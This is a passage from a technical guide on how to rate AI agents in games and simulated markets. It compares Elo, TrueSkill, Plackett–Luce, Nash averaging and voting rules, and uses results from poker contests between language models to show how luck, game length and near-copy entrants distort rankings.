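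*Glicko* adds a second number to each rating to measure its uncertainty. A newcomer's rating moves much more after each game than a regular player's, and the uncertainty grows while a player is away. *TrueSkill*, which Microsoft researchers developed for video games, describes each player's skill as a bell curve and can also rate players from games between teams or among many players.

The poker-bot contest dev.fun uses TrueSkill and ranks entrants by estimated skill minus a margin for uncertainty. The usual margin is three standard deviations, so an agent with an estimate of 30 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 18. It ranks below an agent with an estimate of 27 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores 24. This stops a newcomer from topping the table after three lucky games, but it also lets agents climb just by playing more.

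The *Plackett–Luce* model gives a probability for each possible finishing order. Each player's chance of coming first is its share of the total strength, and the same rule then fills each later place from the players who remain. If A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, they finish in that order with a probability of 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and in the reverse order with a probability of 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. With two players, the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

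Plackett–Luce is a natural choice for a shared market where six firms produce one finishing order a year. Testers could also split each order into 15 pairwise wins and fit Bradley–Terry, but treating those wins as independent games would make the ratings look far more certain than they are.

Basic tournament rating systems assume that games are independent, that one number can describe a player's skill, and that skill changes slowly or not at all. The last assumption fits language models better than people. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rate models across ten games on Game Arena. Because a model's weights stay fixed, they refit Bradley–Terry to all the results instead of tracking changes in skill, and they treat a model with a new harness as a new entrant.

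A bigger problem is that the 100 hands in an episode are not independent, because the poker models can learn an opponent's habits as they play. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole episodes. In a shared market, the tester should resample whole simulated years for the same reason.

### How luck shrinks ratings

Suppose a coin decides some share of the games and skill decides the rest. The better player's chance of winning is then

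observed chance = (1 − luck share) × chance by skill alone + luck share ÷ 2

With a 400-point advantage in skill and a coin that decides 20% of games, the better player wins 0.8 × 91% + 10% = 83% of the time. A rating system will report that as a gap of 272 points:

| Gap by skill alone | Reported gap if a coin decides 20% of games | Reported gap if a coin decides 60% of games |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79 | 39 |
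| 400 | 272 | 118 |
| 800 | 367 | 144 |
| Player who loses only by the coin | 382 | 147 |

Playing more games would make the reported rating gap more precise, but the gap would still be too small. No single multiplier could correct it, because larger gaps shrink by a larger fraction. If a coin flip decides 60% of games, a 100-point gap shrinks by about three fifths and an 800-point gap by more than four fifths.

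Rating gaps from different games are therefore not comparable. In the results of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 mini by 800 Elo points in chess but by only 151 in Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers. Luck alone could shrink an 800-point gap to 151 if coin flips decided 58% of the games. Werewolf assigns roles and teammates at random, which adds luck, but the two models may also be closer in skill at it. The ratings alone don't show how much of the smaller gap is due to luck.

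Game length has a similar effect. Suppose a poker player's average profit per hand is one twentieth of the standard deviation of profit on a single hand. If total profit over many hands roughly follows a bell curve, this player will win 60% of 25-hand games, 69% of 100-hand games and 84% of 400-hand games. The rating gap is then about 70, 140 or 290 points, although nobody's skill has changed. Running a simulated business for a year instead of a month could also spread agents' ratings further apart, or bring them closer together if early luck compounds.

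This also affects ratings that combine several games. Plomecka and colleagues give each of their ten games the same total weight, so that a quick game with many results cannot dominate the overall rating. But equal weights do not undo the shrinking. Suppose A is 400 points more skilled than B at a game without luck, and B is 400 points more skilled than A at a game in which a coin flip decides 60% of results. A wins 91% of the first game and 34% of the second, which averages to 62% and puts A 87 points ahead overall. Games with little luck therefore have more influence on the combined rating, despite the equal weights.

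### What a placing throws away

A rating system that counts only wins treats a $1 lead and a $10,000 lead as the same result. Suppose A finishes $500 ahead of B in nine simulated years and $8,000 behind in the tenth. Winning nine years in ten puts A 382 rating points above B, yet A earns $350 a year less on average. If B had a freak windfall in the tenth year, the rating is probably the better guide to an ordinary year. If A went bankrupt, the rating counts the result that matters most to A's owner as just one loss.

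Team matches in tournament bridge use a compromise, converting the point difference on each deal into *international match points* on a scale that flattens out, so a gap of 250 points earns 6 match points and a gap of 2,500 earns 21. A large win still counts for more than a small one, but a single extraordinary deal rarely decides a long match. The shifted logarithm described earlier has much the same effect on amounts of money.

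Game Arena's poker results show how far money and wins can disagree. The contest ranks models by big blinds won per 100 hands:

| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | 95% interval | Opponents beaten, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.6 | 40 to 54 | 9 |
| o3 | 29.7 | 22 to 38 | 7, with one tie |
| Grok 4 | 27.1 | 15 to 39 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 2 |

Grok 4 came third by winning a lot from a few opponents, such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most money, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro, which finished two places above it. A company that expects weak competitors might reasonably choose Grok 4, but one that expects strong competitors should look at the results of individual pairings.

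Money totals also depend on which models enter. Poker only moves chips from one player to another, so GPT-5 mini's losses equal the combined net winnings of the other nine models. Its presence added 10.5 big blinds per 100 hands to the average opponent's result. A model especially good at beating it gained more.

Ananda Kumar (2026), in *Alpha-Kitten*, found a similar disagreement in a setting without money. Fifty trained agents played Exploding Kittens, a card game with a lot of luck, in a tournament where each agent played every other. The agent that won the most games ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. Some training methods produced agents that beat weak opponents by wide margins, while others produced agents that narrowly beat nearly everyone.

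### Known failures and their remedies

**The order of games** affects Elo ratings when they update after every game. If A and B start level and win one game each, whoever won the later game finishes about three points ahead. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) shuffled 1,000 simulated results between two models into different orders. The ratings were stable when one model won at least 60% of the games, but when the models were nearly equal, the weaker one could finish ahead in a single order. Averaging ratings over 100 or more orders largely fixed this problem.

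With Elo's K-factor at 32, the rating gap between two equally good players keeps fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 75 points, however many games they play. A Bradley–Terry fit to 1,000 games has a standard error of about 11 points and doesn't depend on the order of the games. Elo's constant updating makes sense for people, who improve or get rusty, but for fixed models it mainly adds noise. HoldemAgentBench's *Scoring Methodology* (2026) nevertheless sets K at 32 for its poker agents. It reduces the problem by counting a match as a draw when the confidence intervals overlap.

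A single skill rating can't represent cycles of who beats whom. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat the program Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to represent style, predicted all three favorites correctly.

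Too few games can also produce apparent cycles. Ananda Kumar found cycles in 15% of the trios among the 20 best agents, but if coin tosses decided who was better in each pair, 25% of trios would form one. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found two cycles per sample on average when they drew random samples of 1,000 games from their Werewolf results, and almost none in samples of 31,472 games. Vending-Bench Arena has played only a handful of games between any three models, so a cycle there would be weak evidence that the models' strategies really beat one another in a circle.

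Duplicate entrants can distort everyone else's ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If ten copies of B enter, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because most of A's and C's games are now close ones against copies of B, and these outweigh A's easy wins over C. Near-copies are common on leaderboards, which often include several versions of one developer's model.

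Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, a method in which exact copies of an agent don't affect the ratings. It is based on a game in which two people each pick an agent to play for them, and may pick at random with any probabilities they like. In this game, there is a mix of agents that no rival can beat on average, and the method scores every agent by how it does against that mix.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Nash averaging rates agents by how they score against a mix of opponents that no agent can beat on average. Here the mix is a third of each agent, and all three score the same against it. If a second copy of C enters, a simple average of win rates puts B first with 66%, because B now has two opponents it nearly always beats. A comes last with 34%, although it nearly always beats B. Nash averaging splits C's third between the two copies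 and still rates all the agents equally.

But the method may ignore most of the evidence. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to the eight tasks of AgentBench, an older test of language-model agents, it put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, 13.5% on household tasks and none on the other six. GPT-4 came first in every task except web shopping, yet the method rated it equal to GPT-3.5-turbo. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the method takes control away from the user. A shared market has many players, and *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that extensions of the method to many-player games may lose the protection against copies.

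Voting theory offers methods that leave the weights to the tester. Each game or economy acts as a voter that ranks the agents, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Here is a small example in the spirit of one by Lanctot and colleagues, with five economies and three agents:

| Economy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 3 | C | A | B |
| 4 | C | A | B |
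| 5 | B | C | A |

A and C each win six of their ten pairwise comparisons, so Elo and Bradley–Terry should rate them equally. But C finishes ahead of A in three of the five economies, and ahead of B in three. A rule that selects the agent that beats each of the others head to head would therefore select C.

Suppose a near-copy of B enters and always finishes just behind B. A wins ten of its 15 comparisons and C wins nine, so ratings put A alone in first place, even though neither A nor C has changed. C still beats every other agent head to head. *Ranked pairs*, a voting method that builds its ranking from the clearest head-to-head results first, ranks C first with or without the copy.

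Voting rules can also predict results well. Lanctot and colleagues ranked players using most of a set of 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, then used the rankings to predict finishing orders in the rest. Ranking players by how many opponents they had beaten gave smaller errors than Elo, but another voting rule, which awards points for each place, gave larger ones. Like Elo, all of these rules ignore margins, so an agent that goes bankrupt gets the same last place as one that finishes $1 behind.

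Near-copies of agents can make rankings less accurate under any rating method. In simulations for *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight near-copies to a field of eight agents generally increased the ranking errors. The simplest remedy is to include only one version of each model and to publish the results of every pairing, so that anyone who distrusts the overall ranking can calculate another.

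### How poker contests between models measure uncertainty

Poker contests for AI agents now commonly replay deals, but they score the results differently. In Softmax's arena, players start every hand with equal stacks and use each shuffled deck for two hands, rotating positions in between. Provost and colleagues instead play every model against the same program and correct for luck with AIVAT.

| Contest | How it reduces card luck | Published score |
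|---|---|---|
| Game Arena poker | Replays 100-hand sequences with seats and cards exchanged | Big blinds per 100 hands, with intervals |
| dev.fun | Plays every deck twice with seats exchanged | TrueSkill minus a margin |
| Softmax | Plays every deck twice with positions rotated | Share of chips, then Elo |
| HoldemAgentBench | Replays each deal from every position | Big blinds per 100 hands, and Elo |
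| GTO Wizard Benchmark | Corrects results with AIVAT | Big blinds per 100 hands |

A short contest remains imprecise even when deals are replayed. GPT-5.2's result in Game Arena has an interval of about 7 big blinds either way after 180,000 hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put PokerBattle, a 2025 contest between nine language models, at about 3,800 hands per model. If its hands were equally noisy, its interval would be √(180,000 ÷ 3,800), or 6.9, times as wide. That is about 48 big blinds either way, which is more than GPT-5.2's winning margin.

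Knockout tournaments are even less informative. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced a three-round bracket for the top eight poker models. A model that won 70% of its matches against every rival would win such a bracket only 34% of the time. Game Arena treats the bracket as a public event, with expert commentary, and ranks the models by their results across all pairings.

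Testing every pairing takes more episodes as more models enter. Plomecka and colleagues schedule fewer episodes between models whose order already looks clear, which saved 62% of the episodes in their eight two-player games. They start reducing episodes once the estimated confidence in the order exceeds 95%. At any single check, two equally good models would pass that threshold by luck about one time in ten. The risk of cutting too early is moderate because the cuts are gradual and episodes can resume if the confidence falls.

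Testing every model against the same fixed opponent avoids having to schedule matches between models. Provost and colleagues' opponent was a program that beat Slumbot, a former computer poker champion, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands, and every language model they tested lost to it. Their ranking therefore measures which model loses least to a near-perfect player, which may not be the model that would win most from ordinary players.

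### When to use ratings and when to report money

If all the agents ran in the same worlds against the same opponents, the tester should report their money balances, because these are already comparable and converting them into wins would discard information. This applies to solo tests such as Vending-Bench 2 and to tests with a fixed set of opponents, such as CoffeeBench.

Ratings are useful when agents have faced different rivals, or when their contests are scored in different units, as with a shop and a game of chess. In a shared market with changing groups, the tester can rank the agents at the end of each year, put bankrupt ones last, and fit a Plackett–Luce model to those rankings. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) found that close ranks on agent leaderboards often do not show which of two agents is better, so each rating needs an uncertainty interval.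 The groups also have to overlap, because the ratings of two sets of agents that never share an opponent are not on a common scale.

A tester who wants to take margins of victory into account can rate agents in dollars instead. Each agent gets one number, chosen so that the differences between agents' numbers match the observed gaps in money as closely as possible. Like Elo, this allows comparisons between agents that never met. However, a single extremely large balance can distort the ratings, so it is useful to check them against the finishing orders.

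Testers should report the average balance and the number of bankruptcies alongside whichever rating they choose. Before choosing an agent that leads on rating but trails on average balance, a buyer should find out whether a rival's windfall or the agent's own collapse caused the difference.
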